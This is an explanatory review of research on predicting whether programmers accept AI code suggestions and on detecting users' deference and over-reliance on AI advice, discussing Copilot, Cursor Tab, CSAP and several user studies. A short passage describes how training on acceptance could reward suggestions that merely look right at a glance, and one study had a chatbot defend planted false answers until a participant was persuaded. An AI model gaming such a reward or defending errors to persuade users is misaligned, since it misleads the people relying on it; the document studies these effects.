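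Pressing Tab is an unambiguous acceptance, but rejections are harder to label because few people reject a suggestion by a deliberate act. Copilot recorded a rejection when the programmer typed something else. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) counted one when a developer asked for another suggestion or did nothing for 30 seconds, though an inactive developer may have been away from the keyboard. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for a rejection: the model cannot produce a good suggestion, or the user does not want one at that moment. The log records the same event for both, even though the first calls for a better model and the second for better timing.

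### When to show a suggestion

Suppose an accepted suggestion is worth r, a rejected one costs c, and showing nothing is worth zero. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected value of showing the suggestion is

p × r − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p × (r + c) is greater than c, so the software should show the suggestion when

p > c / (r + c)

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give the example of a reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. The threshold is then 0.25 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.05, and one with a 20% chance has an average reward of −0.05. Only the ratio of r to c matters, so rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same threshold. If Copilot's score was a probability of acceptance, its 15% cut-off implied a reward for acceptance 5.7 times the penalty for rejection (0.85 ÷ 0.15),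 compared with three times in this example.

Somebody still has to decide what r and c are. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measure both in the programmer's time. Checking a suggestion takes time whether or not the programmer accepts it, and accepting it replaces writing the code with editing it. If we ignore the wait for the suggestion to appear, the threshold becomes

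p > checking time / (writing time − editing time)

If checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, editing it takes 5 and writing the code by hand takes 25, the software should show the suggestion when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 20%. But nobody knows these times in advance. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted acceptance instead and chose a fixed threshold.

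A log that ends when a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion also understates the time they spend checking it. In the earlier study where 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own sessions, Mozannar and colleagues found that those who verified a suggestion before accepting it spent an average of 4 seconds doing so. Including checks made after acceptance raised the average to 7 seconds.

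Suggestions take up much less of the user's time in ordinary text. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) uses the time needed to type one character as its unit. Reading a suggestion takes α per character, plus a fixed β for moving the eyes. Accepting a suggestion of n characters therefore saves (1 − α)n − β, and ignoring it loses αn + β. The saving and the loss add up to n, so the display rule gives a threshold of α + β/n. With the paper's default values, that is about 10% for a five-letter completion and 8% for one of 20 letters.

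They then tested nine people and found that looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and 50 if it did not, whatever its length. Given those figures, a program designed only to maximise typing speed would show almost any suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues suspect that speed is too narrow a goal and that satisfaction and convenience matter more, which makes c harder to measure because annoyance can't be measured in milliseconds.

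### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its Tab model both to predict the user's next edit and to recognise when to suggest nothing, instead of using a separate filter. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, handling over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor trains the model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Here the reward depends on what users do with the suggestions. The method, policy gradient, needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't reflect what the current one would suggest. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users and collects their responses in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

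If training works, the model suggests code only in situations where users accept at least a quarter of the time, and it never has to output a probability of acceptance. Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the example and accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer, assuming they gave the model as many opportunities. If the old accept rate was 25% (a figure invented for this example), users rejected 75 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, and would reject about 54 of the 79 the new one makes instead. This helps anyone who finds it distracting to reject suggestions. The post gives no figures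 on whether users kept the code or whether it was any better.

### Filters trained on old logs

The best-documented separate filter is CDHF (conditional suggestion display from human feedback), which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues described in the 2023 paper. They used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, with 168,807 suggestions shown. To save computing time, a first model uses the code and the recent session to decide whether to show a suggestion before one is generated. If that model is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model that also uses the suggestion itself decides whether to show it.

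On past data, CDHF would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time, because programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data.

The filter also hides some suggestions that programmers would accept. Of every 1,000 suggestions shown, programmers accepted 225. CDHF would hide 253, including 13 that they accepted, leaving 212 acceptances among 747 suggestions and raising the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 28%. Mozannar and colleagues report a slightly larger gain, of 7.2 percentage points, because their formula subtracts three lost acceptances instead of 13. GitHub later built a minimal version of CDHF into Copilot.

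The second model's AUC was 0.780 for programmers who were not in its training data and 0.795 when the training data included their other sessions. Without information about the suggestion, the AUC fell to 0.631. In these logs, information about the suggestion therefore improved predictions much more than information about the programmer.

Knowing what the person is doing may also help predict acceptance. The labelling study, known as CUPS after its list of programmer states, found that participants accepted 98% of suggestions while "deferring thought for later" and 12% while thinking about new code to write. Adding the labelled states to a model trained on telemetry raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

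This increase probably overstates what a live detector could achieve. The definition of "deferring thought" includes accepting the suggestion, so the 98% acceptance rate is almost guaranteed. Similarly, Copilot records a rejection when the participant types something else, so "writing new functionality" is almost guaranteed a low rate. Participants also chose the labels after the session, from a video that showed what they had done next.

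The programmer's state just before a suggestion appears is fairer evidence. Programmers accepted 58% of suggestions when they had been waiting for one, compared with about a fifth when they had been writing a prompt. This still suggests that whether programmers want the same code can depend on when it appears.

### CSAP

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report far higher accuracy for a more recent model, CSAP (Code Suggestion Acceptance Prediction). They built it from six months of logs covering 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. The logs contain 66,329 interactions, although the body of the paper gives the total as 66,239.

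The researchers began with more than 50 candidate features in three groups: the developer's habits, the project's history and the circumstances of the suggestion. They kept those that differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions, then removed near-duplicates, which left 12. Seven describe the developer, including how often they accepted suggestions, how many they accepted, how long the suggestions were and how much time passed between them. Four describe the project in similar terms, and the last is the editor's version. The developer and project features are averages or totals over seven days.

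A small neural network combines the 12 features into a probability. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the earliest 80% of the interactions and tested it on the remaining 13,248. They also made a balanced test set by keeping all the acceptances and an equal number of rejections.

They compared CSAP with two baselines. One was Circuit Breaker, a filter the company already used, which relies on numerical features such as the number of lines before the cursor. The other was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a large language model that received CSAP's features in a prompt and had to answer "accept" or "reject". The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows what a program would score if it always predicted rejection.

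| Method | Accuracy, full test set | Accuracy, balanced set | Acceptances found | "Accept" predictions that were right, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAP | 0.973 | 0.922 | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.864 | 0.493 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.574 | 0.384 | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| Always "reject" | about 0.90 | 0.50 | 0% | none made |

The reported figures imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the full test set, so always predicting rejection would be about 90% accurate, which beats both baselines. The reported 69.5% relative improvement over the company's filter is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But CSAP's accuracy is well above 90%, and it finds most of the acceptances with few false alarms, so it is an excellent predictor if the test is sound.

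### What CSAP has learnt

Almost none of CSAP's features concern the suggestion itself. Eleven of them change slowly because they summarise a week, and the editor version changes only with an update. CSAP would therefore give nearly the same score to a good suggestion and a useless one shown a minute apart. It can be right 97% of the time only if acceptances come in long runs, with some developers in some weeks accepting nearly everything and most accepting almost nothing.

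About 86% of the suggestions that CSAP marked "accept" were accepted. People may have accepted suggestions that often, but it would be unusual, since the most accepting of the 21 programmers in the CUPS study accepted 61%.

In the ablations, which removed one feature at a time, accuracy on the full test set fell most without the editor version, from 0.973 to 0.899. Always predicting rejection would also score 0.899, but the reduced model still found 74% of the acceptances. Removing the developer's past acceptance ratio lowered accuracy to 0.908. Removing any other feature had a much smaller effect.

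Jiang and colleagues used the editor version as a stand-in for the version of the underlying AI model, which the company would not disclose. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. The company attributes this to the editor and its code libraries having changed while the model's training data did not. But the version number could also reflect a change in how the editor logs acceptances, or a team that updated late. All of these would improve the prediction, but none of them is a mental state. CSAP would treat two developers with the same acceptance ratio and the same editor alike, even if one checked every suggestion and the other checked none.

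The paper also concludes that developers value quality over speed, because accepted suggestions were associated with longer generation times. That difference appeared in the weekly averages for developers and projects, but individual accepted suggestions did not take significantly longer to generate. The data therefore do not show that anyone accepted a suggestion because it had taken longer.

Some of the accuracy may come from *leakage*, where information about the correct answers has got into the model's inputs or design. The most serious possibility is that the seven-day window used to calculate the acceptance ratio includes the suggestion being predicted. Jiang and colleagues describe the ratio as an average over "all logs" for a developer, and they don't state that the window closes before that suggestion. Their data work out at about 23 suggestions per developer per week. If the window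 includes the current suggestion, a developer who rejected the other 22 would have a ratio of 0 after rejecting it and 1/23 after accepting it, so the ratio would reveal the answer.

Other weaknesses are probably smaller. The researchers selected features using the whole dataset, including the test data. They also compared decision thresholds on the test data, but accuracy only varied between 0.956 and 0.975 across the thresholds they tried. They split the data by date rather than by person, so developers in the test set had probably also appeared in training. That is reasonable for a personalised tool, but it doesn't show how well CSAP would work for a new employee. A rule predicting that each developer will repeat their last decision would have been a better baseline than either of the two they used.

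### Hidden suggestions have no label

We know that programmers rejected 94.7% of the suggestions CDHF would have hidden only because they were shown those suggestions. Once a filter is in use, programmers can't accept or reject the suggestions it hides. Suppose a developer rejects ten suggestions in a row while learning a new library, so the filter scores the next ones low and hides them. The developer's recorded acceptance ratio then stays low because they have nothing to accept, and the filter keeps hiding suggestions they might now want. Retraining on the new logs doesn't help, because the logs don't show whether the developer would have accepted the hidden suggestions. CDHF's training data may have the same gap, because they came from a 2022 version of Copilot, which used the older filter.

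The usual remedy is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide. If the software shows 50 out of 1,000 and users accept six, a reasonable estimate is that they would have accepted about 120 of the 1,000. Users also see 44 suggestions they don't want. Mozannar and colleagues propose a keyboard shortcut for revealing hidden suggestions, which is less annoying but yields labels only when the programmer suspects that a suggestion is there. Policy gradient training already involves some randomness, but a model that has almost stopped making suggestions in some situation will rarely generate the data that would show that users now want them.

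Missing labels also make live filters hard to evaluate. Al Awad and colleagues trained a filter on 2,318 suggestions and added it to a Visual Studio Code plugin at their research centre. The filter predicts acceptance from typing speed, pauses, undo commands and similar behaviour, without reading the code or the suggestion. After they switched it on, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the plugin requested about 35% fewer suggestions from its language model.

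Hiding suggestions cannot account for all of that increase. Before the filter, developers accepted 18.4 of every 100 suggestions. If the filter had removed 35 of those without losing any acceptances, the rate would have been 18.4 out of 65, or 28.3%. Fewer interruptions may have made developers more receptive, but most of the nine active developers had never used an AI plugin in their editor before, so they may also have got better at using it. The study compared the periods before and after the change without a control group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

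### Acceptance and usefulness

Programmers may accept a bad suggestion and delete it a minute later, and a suggestion they reject can still help them. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the function they were trying to remember but passes it the wrong arguments. The programmer types the correct call instead, and the log records the suggestion as rejected.

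One obvious improvement is to count how much accepted code survives. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tested this against users' opinions in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. Their measures included the acceptance rate and the share of accepted suggestions that were unchanged or mostly unchanged after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes.

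The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. Every measure of survival had a weaker correlation, and survival over longer periods generally did worse than survival over shorter ones. This is evidence that people who accept more suggestions feel more productive, but not strong evidence that acceptance measures usefulness. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between users, and perceived productivity is a self-report of the kind that misled METR's developers. The correlation also compares different people rather than changes in one person. If a filter raises someone's acceptance rate by hiding suggestions they would have rejected, their productivity doesn't rise by the same amount and may not rise at all.

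After the CUPS study, Mozannar and colleagues recommended measuring the share of accepted suggestions that survive in the code for some time, such as ten minutes, rather than the acceptance rate. In their data, the acceptance rate was highest when programmers scrutinised suggestions least. While deferring thought, programmers accepted nearly every suggestion but later edited many of them, so only about 46% of all the suggestions they saw stayed in the code unchanged. While verifying, they accepted 80%, and about 66% stayed unchanged.

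Survival is also an imperfect measure. A large suggestion may have saved an hour even if it needs one small correction, and bad code can survive for months because nobody reads it. But measuring survival at least allows for programmers who change their minds after accepting a suggestion.

### When acceptance becomes the target

These differences matter more when a company trains a model on acceptance than when it only reports the acceptance rate, and the same is true when chatbot makers train on thumbs-up ratings. Training a model to maximise acceptance rewards anything that raises it, and one of the easiest ways to raise it is to suggest less code at a time. If each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, all ten lines of a long one are right only 35% of the time. With a flat reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, the average reward is 0.65 for a single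 line and 0.10 for the ten-line block, even though the programmer might well prefer the block.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect with a model they had trained to predict acceptance from the prompt and the suggestion. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and checked which fragment the model scored highest. Every fragment was correct but incomplete, so the full solution was the most useful. When the model was given only the problem description, the highest-scoring fragment could be almost any length. When it was also given the first line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of what remained in over 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was just the first token, such as "return". The researchers caution that the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which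 may have been short.

Scaling the reward with length removes much of the incentive. If the 0.75 is a reward per line, the ten-line block gets an average reward of about 2.5, while the single line still gets 0.65. Cursor's real reward and the one Chitnis and colleagues use both take size into account. But a reward based on pressing Tab is still the same whether or not the programmer checked the suggestion, so training could favour code that looks right at a glance. Nobody has shown that this happens in Cursor, but a rising accept rate would not reveal it.

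Many developers of completion models train on signals other than acceptance. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes rewards based on how closely the output matches reference code. *NES* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference edit exactly, partial credit for a similar edit, and −1 for anything else. Comparing output with a reference avoids rewarding suggestions that users accept without paying attention, but it can penalise an edit that is better than the reference.

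*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes how a second language model grades the suggestions of Copilot's newest inline model during training. Sometimes the best answer is to make no suggestion. The teams then check the model against users' responses in randomised trials, counting how many suggestions users accept, dismiss or ignore and how many accepted characters remain in the code.

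In the project's second phase, the new model and editor changes reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06% per user, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accepted and retained characters also fell slightly, though not significantly, so it is unclear whether users lost anything useful. In a separate test with the model unchanged, the editor stopped showing suggestions again after the user had ignored them, and dismissals fell by 22.40%.

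## Predicting deference and over-reliance

Deference is harder to label than acceptance because it can produce the same result as a careful check. Suppose two students ask a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, and it correctly answers 78°C. One checks the figure in a textbook before writing it down, and the other copies it straight from the chat. Only the second student deferred, but a model trained on final answers cannot distinguish the two because both students hand in the same answer.

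### Getting a label

Researchers mainly get around this by recording what people think before the advice arrives, or by deliberately making some of the advice wrong.

A recorded first answer shows whether people changed their minds after the advice, which lets researchers calculate the weight of advice, but it doesn't show why they changed them. A student who first wrote 70°C and then switched to 78°C may have copied the chatbot or remembered the textbook on seeing the right figure. Answering first also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions in the study by Spillner and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found that participants who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal level of reliance.

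Researchers can use planted errors without collecting a first answer from the user. If the chatbot had said 87°C, the student who checked the textbook would have found the mistake, and the student who copied would have handed it in. The researcher knows which outputs are wrong, so any that survive in the finished work are labelled as over-reliance. They are less certain as labels for deference, because a user may check and still be misled, or may happen to leave out the false detail without checking it. Planted errors also don't directly show whether the user checked the correct answers, though someone who let 18 of 20 errors through probably didn't check those either.

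In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions of fact, each with a chatbot's answer on the page, and deliberately made three of the answers wrong. A browser extension recorded which other pages participants opened. Someone who agreed with a wrong answer without opening another page is about as close to a labelled case of deference as a log can provide, although they could still have checked on a phone.

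Some participants always checked, regardless of the question, and others never did. The decision depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer they were given. This makes checking easier to predict but deference harder to detect. A model could score well by learning each user's habit, much as CSAP seems to do with acceptance, and still miss the one occasion when a usually careful user doesn't check.

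Participants who checked answers with another AI source were more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search were not. People whose chatbot wrote in a warm style agreed with its wrong answers more than people whose chatbot wrote in a neutral style, so a model that predicts over-reliance only from users' habits would miss part of the cause.

Planted errors can go out of date. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment but Guyana by the time the paper was published.

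### What over-reliant users did

Liu and colleagues used planted errors to find out which patterns of mouse and keyboard activity accompany over-reliance. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had 15 minutes for each round of work. They ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, for which the researchers had prepared 11 errors, such as changing "particulates" to "cells". The third task was the trip to Copenhagen, which had 20 planted errors and was the only task in which participants could look things up elsewhere.

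For the article and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the participant's work, so someone who kept 15 of the 20 false travel details scored 0.75. For the ranking task, the researchers measured how much further a participant's ranking was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it, and rescaled the difference to run from 0 to 1.

After discarding incomplete logs, they had 62 participants for the ranking, 70 for the article and 60 for the trip. They turned each recorded action into 37 numbers describing its type, time, page and details such as the length of pasted text. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, reduced each window of actions to 64 numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped windows with similar numbers, without using the scores.

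The researchers repeated this for three tasks and six window lengths, and found 154 clusters. They kept the 54 in which over-reliance scores were similar in the training and test data. In 18 of those, the scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. They read the 20 most typical action sequences in each selected cluster to work out what people were doing, and described five patterns.

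| Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits after pasting | 32 |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start | 22 (article), 13 (trip) |
| Ranking | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking many items in a row | 25 |
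| Article | Fast, rough scrolling followed by one long copy or paste | Clicking, typing and deleting at particular places | 34 |
| Ranking | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting in the chat | No matching pattern | 9 |

These counts come from the paper's summary. The main text gives slightly different counts for some patterns, such as 36 participants instead of 32 for copying and pasting. The paper reports frequencies and counts but no standardised effect sizes, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much more over-reliant a frequent paster is likely to be than an occasional one.

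In the last and most surprising pattern, a long pause and a reworded question went with high over-reliance. Someone designing a detector might take them as signs of healthy doubt. Participants in this cluster did check the ranking, but they did so by questioning the chatbot that had produced it. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and the chatbot defended its false ranking, as instructed. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". If the chatbot had admitted its mistakes when challenged, the same pause might well predict less over-reliance.

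### Whether the patterns mean what they seem to

The researchers compared their interpretations with participants' two-sentence explanations, given after each task, of how they had reached their answer. People with low scores tended to describe having a plan of their own ("I had a rough outline in my mind"), while several with high scores said they had glanced at the chatbot's summary and used it. These accounts are useful support for the interpretations, but the researchers sorted them into categories designed around the same patterns and theories, which made agreement more likely. Each account also covers a whole task, so it can't confirm what a participant was thinking in a particular minute.

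Liu and colleagues had tried to get better evidence in pilot tests. When they asked people to think aloud, unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found the task more demanding. When they asked people to label their actions afterwards, many described the actions again instead. The programmers in the CUPS study were able to label their own sessions, perhaps because they only had to choose from twelve listed states.

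The patterns are correlations, and some have simpler explanations than deference. A participant who pastes six paragraphs a minute may be short of time or bored. Pasting also raises the score directly, because any planted errors in the pasted text are copied too. A participant who wrote a short itinerary from memory would keep few of the 20 errors, even if they believed everything the chatbot told them.

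The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of windows. Because each person has only one score per task, a cluster of several hundred overlapping windows may contain only a handful of independent scores. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, so there is no sensitivity or specificity to report.

The study gives some evidence that over-reliance varies with the situation. It quotes one participant as an example of heavy over-reliance in the ranking task and of low over-reliance in the article task, where they used their own understanding to correct the chatbot's summary. One case proves little, but a detector that gave this person a single fixed label would have been wrong about one of the two tasks.

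### Mouse movements

A detector that used only cursor movements would be inexpensive and would not need access to what users write. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) tested whether cursor paths reveal trust. They asked 146 people to decide whether tweets were too offensive to publish, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. After each tweet, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision.

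When people reported more trust, they finished sooner and moved the cursor faster and along a shorter path. But trust explained only a small part of the variation in these movements, and Dechant and colleagues conclude that the measures may not be enough on their own.

Confidence and trust also had similar effects on movement, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Someone who sees an obviously offensive tweet can move straight to the button without caring what the AI suggests, and someone who trusts the AI completely can make the same movement, but only the second person is deferring. The labels were also self-reports of trust, so even predicting them perfectly would not identify who was deferring.

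### Carrying a state from one decision to the next

A user who has just caught a chatbot in a mistake will probably be more careful with its next answer. A model that treats each decision separately can't account for this. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) accounts for it with a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states. The state affects what they do, and the probability of changing state at each step depends on the current state and, in this version, on recent events.

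A two-state example shows how the calculation works. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a user in the "high" state accepts 90% of an AI's suggestions, and a user in the "low" state accepts 40%. After each suggestion, the user learns whether it was right, and may then change state:

| State now | Chance of being "high" next if the advice was right | Chance of being "high" next if the advice was wrong |
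|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 60% |
| Low | 30% | 10% |

At the start, the software knows nothing about the user and gives each state a 50% chance. It therefore predicts acceptance with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%. The user accepts. People in the high state accept more often, so the software now considers that state more likely:

P(high | accepted) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.65 = 69%

Then the advice turns out to be wrong. The chance that the user will be in the high state for the next decision is 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 45%, and the predicted chance of acceptance falls to 62%. If the advice had been right, these figures would have been 75% and 78%. Suppose the user rejects the second suggestion. People in the high state rarely do that, so the chance that the user was in it falls from 45% to 12%. The software has changed its estimate substantially after two decisions and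 one piece of feedback, without asking the user anything.

Li and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the behaviour of 245 people. Each participant saw 20 profiles, with details such as age and occupation, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave a prediction for each profile and was right on 15 of the 20. Participants learned immediately whether their decision was correct. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. The starting state depended on the first profile and on survey answers about topics such as education and familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues tried two to six states, and three fitted the data best.

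The model predicted whether people would accept the AI's recommendation better than every alternative tested, including general machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of following the AI. Removing the feedback on the previous decision made its predictions noticeably worse, while removing the details of the current task had a smaller effect.

It is less clear that the hidden states are levels of trust. The researchers named them "low", "medium" and "high" after fitting the model, based on how often people in each state accepted the AI's recommendation, and did not compare them with anyone's reported trust. Under the definitions used here, the states are tendencies to rely on the AI.

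Some of the fitted state changes would also be strange if interpreted as changes in trust. The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely each change was when advice that people had accepted proved right rather than wrong.

| State before | To low | To medium | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +19.3 | −23.4 | +4.1 |
| Medium | −11.5 | +12.4 | −0.9 |
| High | −7.4 | −7.5 | +14.9 |

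The bottom two rows make sense, since good advice made people less likely to drop to a lower state. In the top row, however, people in the low state were unexpectedly more likely to stay there after accepting good advice than after bad advice. One possible explanation is that the model also lets feedback affect the next decision directly, so the states capture only the variation in decisions that this direct effect does not explain. The model can still predict well in that case, but it would be unwise to interpret the state as what the user feels.

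The model has two more limitations for detecting deference. First, it counts every final answer that matches the AI's as acceptance, including answers that people would have given anyway. Second, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work without immediate feedback, which chatbot users often don't get. The Copenhagen user, for example, may not discover that the price was wrong until they reach the museum.

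*When To Seek Help* (2024) models a person who supervises a robot and decides whether to let it carry out a task by itself. The model has just two states, high and low trust, but the decision also depends on how complex the task is. The same person may therefore let the robot handle an easy object and take over for a hard one without any change in trust.

*Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) questions the assumption in ordinary Markov models that people have a definite judgement of an AI's reliability even when nobody asks for it. It uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe a judgement that may be indefinite until someone asks. If this is right, some users have no definite level of trust between questions, and a detector that always reports one is overconfident.

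### Estimating the missing first answer

Li, Lu and Yin returned to the problem in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, which tries to estimate what people would have decided without advice. In their experiment, 202 people judged whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. Of these, 53 worked without AI. The researchers used those 53 people's decisions to estimate how much weight people give to each fact when they are on their own. They then treated the advice as something that changes the weights:

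chance of answering "diabetes" = logistic[(w + s × c × δ) · x]

Here x is the patient's facts and w is the person's own weights for them. The dot means multiplying each fact by its weight and adding the results. The AI's confidence is c, and s is +1 if the AI recommends "diabetes" and −1 if it doesn't. The last term, δ, describes how the person's weights respond to advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's own weights give a patient's facts a total of −0.4, which means a 40% chance that the person answers "diabetes". The AI recommends "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9. This person's δ adds 1 to the total at full confidence, so here it adds 0.9. The total rises to 0.5, and the chance of answering "diabetes" rises to 62%. A person with a negative δ would move away from the advice.

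The framework also covers two other forms of assistance. When people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, it rules out weights that don't fit their first answer and estimates separately how they respond when the AI agrees and when it disagrees. When people see only an explanation, which highlights the two most influential facts, it estimates how far their attention shifts to those facts. The researchers fitted these responses to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half.

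| Form of assistance | Accuracy of the framework | Accuracy of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Own answer first, then the recommendation | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Explanation only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The framework's main advantage is in cases where people see the recommendation immediately, which is how most assistants work. Its accuracy is highest, at 82.5%, when people answer first, but prediction is easier there because the first answer is an input. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that assumes people keep their first answer, so we can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from predicting when someone will change their mind.

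These figures are for final decisions. Detecting deference depends more on how well the model predicts decisions made without AI, which it did with 67.3% accuracy. If an assistant used the model to fill in a user's missing first answer, about one answer in three would be wrong. The assistant would often conclude that the AI had changed a user's mind when the user would have given the same answer anyway. The model might still give a reasonable estimate of how much advice influences a group.

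The results also show why strong influence alone should not count as deference. Participants who scored highest on a short test of reflective thinking responded more strongly to immediate recommendations than those who scored lowest. The researchers suggest that reflective people may have sensed how accurate the AI was. It was right 87% of the time, so following it was often sensible.

### Relying too much or at the wrong times

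Suppose a detector finds that someone follows an AI in 90% of the cases where the two disagree. Whether this is a problem depends on how often the AI is right and whether the person can tell when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues measure the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from relying at the wrong times.

In an invented case, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 questions of one kind and 15 of the 50 questions of another. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40. An ideal decision-maker who could tell the two kinds apart would follow the AI on the first kind and ignore it on the second, getting 45 + 35 = 80 answers right.

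One user, Ana, might follow the AI on 50 questions, the ideal number, but choose them at random. Another, Ben, might follow it on 90 and keep his own answer only on ten questions where the AI is weak.

| | Ideal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the user follows the AI | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 | 64 |
| Wrong AI answers followed | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
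| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ben gets 14 more questions right than Ana, but the usual count of over-reliance makes him look worse because he follows 33 wrong answers from the AI and she follows 20. Ana would do better if she followed the AI every time.

Guo and colleagues calculate the two losses like this:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

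R is the ideal score, here 80, and R₀ is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it, here 60. B is the person's actual score. Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as this person does. For Ana, Rᵐ is 80, because she follows the AI the right number of times, so her whole loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. For Ben, Rᵐ is 64, which is also his actual score, so his whole loss comes from relying on the AI too much. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a multiple of what the ideal decision-maker gains by combining the two sources.

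Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations led them to over-rely on it. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that participants did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgements. Guo and colleagues therefore consider that experiment badly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

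The method requires researchers to know the correct answers and what people would have said without the AI, and to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do. That last estimate is difficult when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only once in the data, a program can memorise whether the AI was right about it, and the "ideal" score will be too high. Guo and colleagues used this optimistic estimate for their main results and checked their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

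The losses are also measured over a set of decisions, so they can't serve as labels for a single paste or a ten-second window. A detector of frequent pasting might identify Ben, who relies too much on the AI, but it would miss Ana, because her pasting looks normal. Detecting her problem would require information about which of the AI's answers were worth following.

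## Detecting vulnerability from conversations, phones and gambling accounts

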